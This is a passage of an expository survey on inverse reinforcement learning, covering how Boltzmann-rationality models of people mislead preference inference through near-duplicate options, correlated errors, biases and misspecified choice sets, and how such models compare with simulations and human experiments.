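An observer can avoid counting steps by treating each whole route as one choice, but then its predictions depend on how many routes there are. Suppose a man wants to get to the far side of a park. One path goes round the left side, and nine go round the right, differing only in which trees they pass. All ten are equally good. The whole-trajectory model gives each path a probability of 10%, so it predicts that he will go right 90% of the time. Most people would see two ways round the park and expect him to go right closer to half the time.

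An observer who uses this model to infer the man's values can find a preference he doesn't have. If he doesn't care which way he goes and takes the left path half the time, the model fits his behaviour only if he values that path more than each of the nine paths on the right. With β at 1, the difference has to be the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units, which is as strong as his preference for avoiding two extra blocks of walking. A more detailed map with 99 paths on the right would raise the difference to 4.6.

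*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets out McFadden's derivation of the formula, in which the part of each option's value hidden from the observer is an independent draw from the same distribution. When ten routes are otherwise equal, each is equally likely to get the best draw, so the man takes one of the nine right-hand paths nine times out of ten. But if he likes one of those paths for its shade or view of the pond, he probably likes the other eight for the same reason, so their hidden parts should be correlated. If the hidden parts were identical, the nine paths would share a single draw and he would go right half the time.

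Luce's ratio rule assumes that adding an option never changes the odds between the others, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows how this assumption can affect language models trained on people's choices between answers. Suppose a model has to guess someone's favourite pet, and people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", they choose each half the time. If "feline" is added, the rule gives each word a third, so the share for "dog" drops although nobody has changed their mind about dogs. The paper proposes another model of choice in which the share for "dog" stays at a half.

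The per-action version of the formula avoids the problem only if the nine right-hand paths share their first stretch, so its prediction depends on where the mapmaker drew the forks. If all ten paths leave from the same gate on the map, this version also gives the left path a 10% probability.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that near-duplicates are normal in robotics. A robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, and most of these movements have close neighbours. A movement through open space has many, while one through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few. Methods such as the one in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still divide each trajectory's weight by a sum over every possible trajectory from the starting point, so each near-duplicate counts as a separate option.

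### Correcting for similarity

Bobu and colleagues reduce the weight of a trajectory when there are many others like it:

P(ξ | R) ∝ exp(β × R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar each is to ξ. It is largest when the two have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. In the park, each right-hand path has nine near-identical paths in its sum, counting itself, so it gets a ninth of its former weight. The left path keeps its full weight, and the prediction returns to 50%. The idea comes from an economic model by Gul and colleagues in which a buyer first picks an attribute, such as "green", and then a car that has it.

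To test the correction on people, Bobu and colleagues asked online volunteers to choose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short routes, one on each side of the obstacle, and a worse route through it, included as an attention check. In this group, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, close to the original right-hand route and equally short. The Boltzmann model predicted from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, while the corrected model predicted no change. In the experiment, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann model's prediction but not from the corrected model's.

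The second group had only 37 people, so its figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The additional routes may have drawn some people to the right or none, but they fairly clearly drew fewer than the Boltzmann model predicted. Neither model predicted people's preference for one of the three right-hand routes, probably because people cared about something the models didn't include, such as distance from the obstacle.

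Better predictions of behaviour should lead to better inferences about what people want, but only if people choose the way the corrected model describes. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of the two models and tried to recover the preferences behind them. Each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated. The researchers found that a Boltzmann observer learns too little from a movement with many near-copies, because the alternatives make it look improbable, and too much from a movement with few.

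Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. The arm can make too many movements to list, so the observer compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. A good method should give much the same answer whichever sample it gets. In the laptop task, the corrected model was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 movements, and there was no difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They didn't know the participants' true preferences, so they couldn't tell which model was more accurate.

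The correction also requires choosing which features make two trajectories similar. If the features include which trees a path passes, the nine paths count as nine different options again. If they leave out the side of the park, the left path counts as one more copy of the same option. Bobu and colleagues list this as a limitation, though in a simulation their model still outperformed the Boltzmann model when the observer didn't know about two of the features that affected similarity.

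The principle of maximum entropy still requires such decisions, because the most spread-out distribution depends on what it is spread over. Jessica Taylor gives the Bertrand paradox as an example in *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*. Suppose we draw a random line across a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is a third if we maximise entropy over the line's endpoints, making every pair equally likely, but a half if we maximise it over the line's distance from the centre, making every distance equally likely.

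Taylor's essay, which is about intelligent agents in general, gives a more exotic case of the same problem. Suppose an observer who knows only Newtonian physics watches someone build a quantum computer. The observer has no concept of quantum computing, so it can't describe the builder's goal and might guess that the builder strongly prefers one very particular arrangement of matter.

### One mistake that looks like many

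The per-action formula multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, so it treats each error as independent of the others. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe an observer that infers a woman's goals from the keys she presses on her laptop. She keeps forgetting her passwords and has to reset them, so the observer might conclude that she wants to reset passwords.

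In the typing example, a typist who is 99% accurate has about a 0.02% chance of hitting any particular wrong key. Suppose she enters an old ten-character password that differs from the new one in every position. The formula treats this as ten independent slips, with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁷, when in fact she forgot once that the password had changed and then typed accurately. A reward function under which she enjoys the reset page will therefore explain her keystrokes far better than one under which she wants to log in, even if it seemed implausible beforehand.

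The man at the junction can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose that one time in ten he sets off for the wrong place out of habit, and then walks straight there. If he walks three blocks to the left, the odds that he wants bread should be 9 to 1. The per-action formula with β = 1 gives odds of about 400 to 1, because it assumes that he reconsidered at every corner. Procrastination is similar, since a person who puts off writing a paper for a week is unlikely to have made seven unrelated mistakes.

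One response is to treat a person's tendencies as fixed for a while. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions, so after someone makes a few odd choices, it predicts more of the same kind. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality with a known reward and a fixed β makes the same predictions after six actions as before the first.

### Choosing among subgoals

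People plan a trip across town by choosing between a few methods they know, such as walking or taking a taxi, and then carrying one out, rather than by choosing each footstep. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) built this habit into the observer's model. They point out that a person may take a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be faster. An observer who assumes that the person considered every way of travelling could wrongly conclude that the person likes sitting in taxis.

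In one version of the model, a person has a set of skills, each a routine for getting somewhere with a rule for when it ends. Single actions count as very short skills. The person chooses among the skills by the Boltzmann formula and then follows the chosen one to its end. The observer sees only the moves, so it has to consider every way of dividing them into skills. Five moves north could be five separate decisions or one decision to go to the station. The observer works out the probability of each division under a candidate reward function, then adds these probabilities to get the probability of the observed moves.

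Cundy and Filan first tried this on a simulated taxi driver, who picks up and delivers passengers on a grid of 25 cells. Each move carries a penalty of 1, except that up to five cells have no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver likes them. The observer has to work out which cells these are. The driver's skills are useful but imperfect. For instance, the driver might know the way to a workplace next to a landmark and go there first, even when a more direct route exists.

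A standard Boltzmann observer assigned less and less probability to the true reward function as it observed more trips, because a mistaken set of free cells explained the detours better than a long run of independent errors. An observer given the driver's skills continued to assign the true reward function a high probability. In a harder test, the observer was given only that the driver had up to three skills, each leading to one of 16 cells. After five trips, it assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the standard observer assigned it less than 0.03.

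The simulated driver planned exactly as the model assumes, so a large advantage was to be expected. Cundy and Filan also used records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. After seeing the first few clicks, the observer had to infer which of two articles was the player's target. Both were the same number of links away, so guessing would succeed half the time. The standard model averaged 62% accuracy. Adding skills for reaching well-known pages, such as United states or Europe, raised this to 66%.

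That is a modest gain, and a method by West and Leskovec that used hand-picked features of the articles did better. Cundy and Filan's model worked best with about 150 familiar pages and a β of 0.4 for the player's choices among routes. They set β at 3.0 for following a route to a familiar page, and found that other values made little difference as long as they were well above 0.4. A model with two levels can therefore allow for a person who, like the typist with the wrong job, carries out plans reliably but chooses among them much less reliably.

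Someone still has to choose the hierarchy, because there are far too many possible skills for an observer to consider them all and infer the right ones from behaviour. A skill that assigns one of four moves to each of the taxi driver's 25 cells can take about 10¹⁵ forms, and the observer would have to consider every possible set of them. Cundy and Filan made the harder test manageable by limiting it to about 700 sets, based on their own idea of the skills a driver would have. They write that "daunting problems" remain before the method can handle realistic plans, and suggest that very good models of human behaviour might narrow the possibilities.

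More computing power would not remove the objection, because the choice of hierarchy also determines what counts as a mistake. If the driver has a skill for going to work, the detour shows only that the driver took a familiar route, whereas without that skill it is evidence that the driver likes the street. A large enough skill could contain everything a person ever does, like Mindermann and Armstrong's planner with hard-coded behaviour.

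In practice the choice is often less arbitrary than this. People know a good deal about one another's skills and can infer more from varied behaviour. Someone who misspells words in emails on every subject is probably a poor typist, not someone who likes misspelling. This inference works best for skills that people use for many purposes. If a driver takes only one route to work, an observer has little to compare it with.

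### Deciding what counts as an action

Every example so far has assumed that the observer receives a clean record of moves or keystrokes. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most records of human behaviour are not this clean. They imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane. The video skips forward in time and shows little of what the pilots know, and an important action may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. The observer has to work out what the pilots did before it can infer any values.

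Deciding which of a person's movements count as actions already requires assumptions about their mind. Suppose someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the observer counts the blow as an action, it becomes evidence that the pilot wanted to hurt the attacker. If the observer counts it as a reflex, like a sneeze, it may reveal nothing about the pilot's values. A program that labels actions in video would apply whatever rule it had learned. Inverse reinforcement learning can't correct that rule, because its data don't include the mental processes that connect what a person wants with how their body moves.

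Data from computers is cleaner, since a website can record exactly what a user saw and clicked. But many people hardly use computers, and clicks are little evidence of what someone wants from physical activities. The record also doesn't show which level of description is right. The woman who resets her password has pressed 40 keys, failed to log in and forgotten something, but only the last of these descriptions includes her mistake.

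Language models may be good at producing the third description, because they are trained on so much text about why people do things. But a comment on *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* raises the difficulty that they work on descriptions of behaviour, so someone or something must first put the raw behaviour into words. The description "She forgot her password" already implies that the reset was unwanted, while "She opened the reset page for the fifth time this month" doesn't indicate whether it was.

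Steinhardt and Evans give a reason to doubt that an observer can find the right level of description by checking which one predicts behaviour best. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the first model. Finer descriptions make this worse. If the observer records eight working hours a day and the goal takes up only one hour of the hundredth day, the wrong model predicts 799 of the 800 hours correctly.

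Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that a model with the right goal would also predict the details better, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. They find this reasonable, but recall that researchers once expected language models built on grammatical structure to predict text better than models that treated a sentence as a string of words, and the simpler models predicted better. They suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. An observer would already need some idea of which days mattered to the person to do that.

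## Simulations in which the true values are known

The invented numbers in the last section show how an observer can go wrong, but not how large its errors tend to be. Measuring those errors with real people is difficult because nobody knows their true reward functions. Researchers have therefore simulated people and chosen the reward functions themselves.

### How the simulations work

A researcher gives a simulated person a reward function and a flaw, such as short-sightedness, and records what the person does. An observer infers the reward function from this record, usually with a Boltzmann model, and the researcher compares the inferred function with the true one.

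Chan, Critch and Dragan didn't use volunteers in *Human irrationality* because an experimenter can't choose which biases a volunteer has. People also have several biases at once, including some that psychologists haven't discovered yet. Asking volunteers for their reward functions wouldn't help, because the same biases could affect their answers.

Chan and colleagues produce each flaw by changing the Bellman update, the calculation a planner repeats to work out how good each situation is. The update adds the reward for the best available action to the discounted value of the situation that follows. Lowering the discount rate makes the simulated person short-sighted, and replacing the best action with a Boltzmann-weighted average makes the person noisy. To simulate people who overestimate their control over events, the researchers raise each outcome's probability to a power and rescale the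 results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, someone with an 80% chance of keeping their footing on ice plans as if the chance were 94%.

A simulation can show the size and direction of the error that a particular flaw causes, but not which flaws real people have or how strong those flaws are. The simulated worlds are also mostly tiny, and the observer's list of candidate reward functions usually includes the right one, which no one can guarantee outside a simulation.

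### A procrastinator who seems not to care

Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day she has waited. After the ninth day it is too late to earn R. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. The observer knows how much utility she loses by working and has to infer R.

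A perfectly rational Alice would work on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing. One observer assumes that she is rational apart from Boltzmann (softmax) noise, and estimates the amount of noise along with R. After watching her relax for six days, it is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does the work, the observer concludes that her choices are very noisy. Its average estimate of R then returns almost to where it started, so it has learned very little from nine days of observation about how much she cares.

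A second observer allows for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically. Suppose she divides each future cost or reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives, and the reward R is 4, due on day ten. On each of the first eight days, working now would cost her 1, while working tomorrow seems to cost only 0.5, so she puts it off. On the ninth day she can't delay any longer, and she works because the reward due the next day counts as 2, which is more than the cost. Because the second observer considers this explanation for her delay, it never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task.

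Steinhardt and Evans chose Alice's behaviour, not her reward function, so there is no true R to compare with these estimates. But Alice did the task in the end, which suggests that she thought it was worth doing. The first observer's mistake would matter most in an assistant that acts before the deadline. On day six, it might cancel the task to give her more time to relax.

### Inferring flaws and preferences together

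In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) extended this approach to infer people's preferences, false beliefs and time inconsistency at once. Their observer applies Bayes' rule to a large set of possible people, each with a different combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise.

In their main example, a woman walks through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but the path passes a doughnut shop and she goes in instead. This route isn't the best one for either preference, because she never reaches the café and another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to her starting point. The observer concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is a "naive" hyperbolic discounter, who doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. If she is naive, she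 must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passes the shop.

A "sophisticated" discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The woman could instead have taken this route because she likes noodles and believed that the town's noodle shop, which is closed, was open. If she knew that it was closed, her walk is no evidence about whether she likes noodles. The observer keeps both explanations, and the stronger her inferred belief that the shop was open, the stronger her inferred liking for noodles.

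The method can infer a preference for the option a person chooses less often. After seeing someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, the observer gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. An observer that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. A probability of 0.59 is only slightly above one half, and it rises as the observer's prior probability of heavy noise falls.

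Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips on which the walker had favoured the café, then asked them to rate explanations for the two routes. They rated temptation highest for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second. The observer's conclusions were similar. But the walker had no true preferences to check these conclusions against, so people and the observer could both be wrong.

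### What a biased person can reveal

Chan and colleagues compared how much an observer could learn from a rational simulated person and from a flawed one, using 20 small random worlds and 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew which flaw the person had and how strong it was. For every flaw they tried except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from the flawed person than from the rational one.

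A rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In one grid, a rational walker always goes round a hole to reach a large reward, whether or not there is a small reward nearby. A short-sighted walker goes for the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from the route whether it has any value.

The same effect appeared with a simulated driver who had one of four reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same manoeuvre, and the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, which is no better than guessing. When the driver planned three steps ahead, that probability rose to about 50%, because a driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake.

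These gains depend on the observer knowing about the flaw. When the observer treated every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β at 10, its accuracy fell by far more than the differences in accuracy between flaws. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward without noticing a larger one further away. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the walker compared the two, and concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to the walker.

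Part of this damage may come from fixing β at 10, which treats people as quite reliable. Chan and colleagues also measured error by the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In many cases, though, an observer could do better just by knowing the type of flaw and guessing its strength. An observer that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still outperformed the Boltzmann observer.

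### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packets of peanuts. A shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging and buys it, although the other is cheaper and contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

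To measure the effect of a robot being wrong about a person's options, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. Reaching the far corner earned a reward of 2, and the robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and long routes. The robot assumed a different set of options from the one the person had, and the researchers compared its later performance with what it would have achieved if it had known the real options.

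In the worst case, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences. The person disliked both lava and long routes but had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The set of options in the robot's model left out the other bad route and included several shorter ones with less lava. The person's route was the longest in this set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person was trying to maximise both length and lava.

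This can happen when the robot overlooks some of the person's options and also wrongly assumes the person had a better one. Over 24 such runs, the robot lost 2.06 on average, about the value of reaching the corner. When the robot made only the second mistake, the average loss was 0.23. The median loss was zero in both groups, so a few large losses, the largest being 24.7, account for most of the difference.

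Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should, when unsure, assume a larger choice set. If the robot's set contains everything the person considered, and the person considered at least two options of different value, the person's choice can't look like the worst one available. But this doesn't help with the shopper, who noticed only one packet. The robot made its mistake because its choice set was already larger than the shopper's. A larger set may also contain more near-duplicates, which distort the probabilities the Boltzmann formula gives.

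### How quickly the errors grow

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the observer's model of the human.

They proved that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car. For any record of behaviour, they could construct a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. This person departs from the observer's assumptions only at the exact actions in the record. A driver, for example, would have to be especially likely to turn the wheel by 10.3 degrees but not by 10.2 or 10.4, which is unlikely of a real driver.

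More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also proved that the squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the mismatch between the model and the person's behaviour, provided that choice probabilities respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause someone to switch from preferring chocolate to preferring vanilla. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

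The result covers discount rates, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slightly wrong rate removes any useful guarantee. But Hong and colleagues assume that the behaviour is compatible with only one reward function, which excludes reward functions with large amounts that cancel, like those at the café. Their limit can also be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. For discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, five actions and rewards of at most 1, it allows a mismatch of up to 500, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

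In their simulations, the errors stayed well below such limits. One set of simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a distant goal whose value the observer had to infer. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the mismatch.

The researchers then used a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the observer infers where the player is trying to land. They recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, so they crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play misjudged their target, but its error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitating program into its model of the player.

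This is reassuring about small mismatches, but the observer had to infer only one number in each test. The researchers also improved the observer's model by mixing in the policy that had produced the behaviour, which nobody observing real people has access to.

An observer with more to infer must also assume a form for the reward function. Suppose that being near a red object is good if a blue one is also close and bad otherwise. A sum of separate scores for each object can't express this. In a simulated world with a reward of this kind, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got better results by calculating rewards from distances in a curved space. "Hyperbolic" in the title refers to this geometry, not to discounting.

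### Fitting β to the person

The simplest repair is to keep the Boltzmann formula and measure β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this by giving people a reward function to act on and finding the β that made their behaviour most likely. They then used this β to infer reward functions the observer didn't know.

The simulations showed that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. In the junction example, suppose a man who wants stamps walks a block towards the bakery by mistake. If the observer assumes that β is 5 when it is really 1, the Boltzmann formula gives this mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000 instead of 12%, so the observer becomes almost certain that he wants bread. Underestimating β only makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion.

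Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β to people with biases that the formula doesn't describe. Compared with setting β to 1, fitting it reduced the errors for short-sighted people and for those who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on one task didn't suit the next. For all these biases, an observer given the true bias often did much better than one that only fitted β.

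The researchers then tested the method on seven people, who demonstrated routes across a grid and chose between pairs of routes for five different reward functions. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four. The controls for the demonstrations were slippery, so people made many mistakes, and the fitted β gave better results than a β of 1. Fitting β made little difference for the choices between pairs, which people got nearly right. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose which kind of evidence to ask for. This fits the simulations, in which a careless person revealed more by comparing two routes than by demonstrating one.

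Seven people is a small sample, and a β of 1 is an easy standard to beat, since its meaning depends on the units of reward. The method also works only if people act on a reward function that someone else gives them, which is possible in a game with points but much harder for decisions such as choosing a job. Someone who is careful in the game may not be equally careful when choosing a job.

### Learning the flaw from data

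A more ambitious fix is to learn everything about how the person plans, including the flaws. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to predict behaviour from a map and a reward function, then searched for the reward function that made the network's predictions match the person's behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong's proof implies that inferring both a person's rewards and how they plan requires extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in every task. In one version, they also assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 tasks, and trained the network on those first. In the other, they used no true rewards but assumed that people are not far from optimal, so the network started out as a nearly perfect planner.

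They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated people, including hyperbolic discounters and people who were overconfident or too cautious, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table gives the average share of the possible reward that a robot would earn by acting on the inferred reward function.

| How the observer modelled the person | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
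| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the proof. When the simulated person was optimal, the unaided network correctly predicted the person's moves on new maps 72% of the time, compared with 62% and 64% for the two aided networks. Yet the reward functions the unaided network inferred were nearly worthless. Shah explained in a podcast interview with Filan that the true rewards were roughly balanced between positive and negative, so a robot acting on a random reward function would also earn about zero.

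For an optimal person, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned less than 90% because the network could only approximate good planning. The exact planner modelled people as nearly optimal, but it still earned at least 96% with noiseless people who discounted hyperbolically, were overconfident or were too cautious. It earned less than 9% with a person whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise.

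Bias therefore did much less damage in Shah and colleagues' simulations than in those of Chan and colleagues. One likely reason is that the two groups measured error differently. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could often score well by finding the best square on the map and staying there, even if it was wrong about every other square. Chan and colleagues counted any uncertainty about the reward function as an error.

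In the interview, Shah partly defended the Boltzmann model because it gives every action a reasonable probability and makes better actions more likely. But Shah expected it to mistake people's systematic errors for things they want.

### People who are still learning, or never do well

In these simulations, people's flaws mostly stay the same, but real people can learn. Someone new to a town, for example, may try several restaurants before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer from such a person. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best restaurant, for instance by assuming it is the one the person chose last. It can't work out how much the person likes the others, because people with different opinions of them could all settle on the same one.

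The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing by the Boltzmann formula while their estimates of the rewards become accurate. The observer can then work out all the rewards from how often the person visits each restaurant, provided the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards. Someone who continues to make random mistakes reveals more than someone who stops, as in the simulations of Chan and colleagues.

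Sometimes nobody in the data does well, even after practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 20 people crossing a grid with 20 shortcuts. Each person knew a different shortcut, so all 20 together knew every one, but most people walked past any given shortcut. A Boltzmann observer tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do most often, so it was likely to undervalue the shortcuts. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, its error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, where 0 is perfect.

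Kim and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann formula with a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour. Their observer keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit, so each new person can rule out more functions. It then picks the remaining function that best separates these people from a much worse planner. Its error fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20.

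The method was also tested on a small language model, using examples from five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. With the Boltzmann method, the average was 32%, which is worse than chance.

With this method, the observer doesn't need to know what kind of mistakes people make, only how bad they are. If the limit on how bad the mistakes can be is too strict, it can exclude the true reward function, and if it is too loose, it excludes very little. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them. Someone still has to decide when to stop, and behaviour alone can't show how far a person is from getting what they want.

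## Tests against real human behaviour

Simulated people make only the mistakes that researchers give them, so researchers have also compared models with real people's judgements and actions. In an attribution test, viewers watch a figure move about and say what they think it wants, and a model does well if its inferences match their answers. A prediction test measures how well a model predicts people's moves in a game whose aim the researchers already know.

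A model can pass an attribution test without recovering anyone's goals. If a hundred people see a man enter a bakery and all conclude that he wants bread, a model that outputs "bread" matches their judgment, but it is wrong if he went in to ask for directions. Prediction tests examine how people actually act, but usually in a game with a given goal, so there are no unknown values to infer.

### Goals that viewers see in a moving dot

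Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused at certain points, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

The researchers compared three models that infer goals by inverse planning. All three used the Boltzmann formula for the dot's moves but differed in the kinds of goal they allowed. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change after any step. In the third, it could visit one other place on the way to its goal. A fourth model was a rule of thumb that took the dot's goal to be whatever it had last moved towards.

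In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the average human answer, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model assumed about the dot | Judging during the path | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
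|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The latest move shows the goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths led fairly directly to one goal. The models differed more when the dot went round a wall that had a gap. A dot heading for B would have had a shorter route through the gap, so going round suggested A. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well. The rule of thumb gave the two about the same rating. Viewers evidently took into account the route the dot had not taken, as inverse planning does.

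The best value of β depended on which goals a model allowed. In the first experiment it was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2 for the model with changing goals. If the goal is fixed, a detour can only be explained as an error, so the model needs a lower β, which makes errors more likely. A low β can therefore mean that the modeller left something out of the list of goals.

These results are good evidence that people interpret simple movements roughly as a Boltzmann observer would. They provide little evidence about whether such interpretations are right, since the researchers drew the paths themselves. Baker and colleagues think people may find their way through mazes nearly optimally, in which case the interpretations would often be right. But they also say that people's intuitive model of action may be simpler than the way people act, just as intuitive physics is simpler than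 actual physics.

### Viewers who allow for bad plans

A Boltzmann-rational person knows the best plan and sometimes fails to follow it. Real people also make planning mistakes, such as leaving the house without their keys. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a model that allows for such mistakes, building on earlier work by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and others.

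The modelled person searches a limited number of steps ahead for a promising plan, carries it out and then plans again. The number of steps varies at random, and the search sometimes pursues a less promising option. The person can also take an unplanned action by mistake, or briefly confuse the goal with a similar one. An observer using this model tracks several hundred guesses about the person's goal, plans and mistakes, and drops those that stop fitting the person's behaviour.

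In one of the two games, a player collects coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one display, a player wants a red gem behind two doors. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, viewers and the new model both inferred that the player wanted the red gem. A Boltzmann observer, which assumes that the player had planned the whole route, lowered its probability for the red gem and gave more weight to a yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key.

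In the other game, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When a player stacked "paer", viewers concluded that the word was "pear". The Boltzmann observer assigned a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In both examples, the Boltzmann observer treated a failed attempt at one goal as progress towards another.

Across all displays, the new model's answers correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 viewers in the gem game and at 0.86 with those of 27 viewers in the word game. It matched people better than the Boltzmann model in both games, but not for every kind of mistake. In the gem game, the Boltzmann model was slightly better when the only mistakes were slips. In the word game, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the player could correct them in a move or two. The new model seems to matter most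 when a mistake has lasting consequences.

Like the Boltzmann model, the new model needed refitting for each game. The best β for the Boltzmann model was 0.125 in the gem game and 2 in the word game, although every move carried a penalty of 1 in both. The new model could keep the same planning limits and rate of slips, but the randomness of its search had to change by a factor of 25.

People may be able to allow for a mistake without recognising it. The researchers asked viewers of the word game whether a mistake had occurred. When one had, 70% noticed it, but viewers correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

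The researchers designed every display, so they knew the true goals and could check that viewers were right about the red gem and "pear". But they also put into the displays the kinds of mistake that the new model includes. The experiment shows how viewers interpret such mistakes but doesn't measure how often people make them.

### Errors that persist

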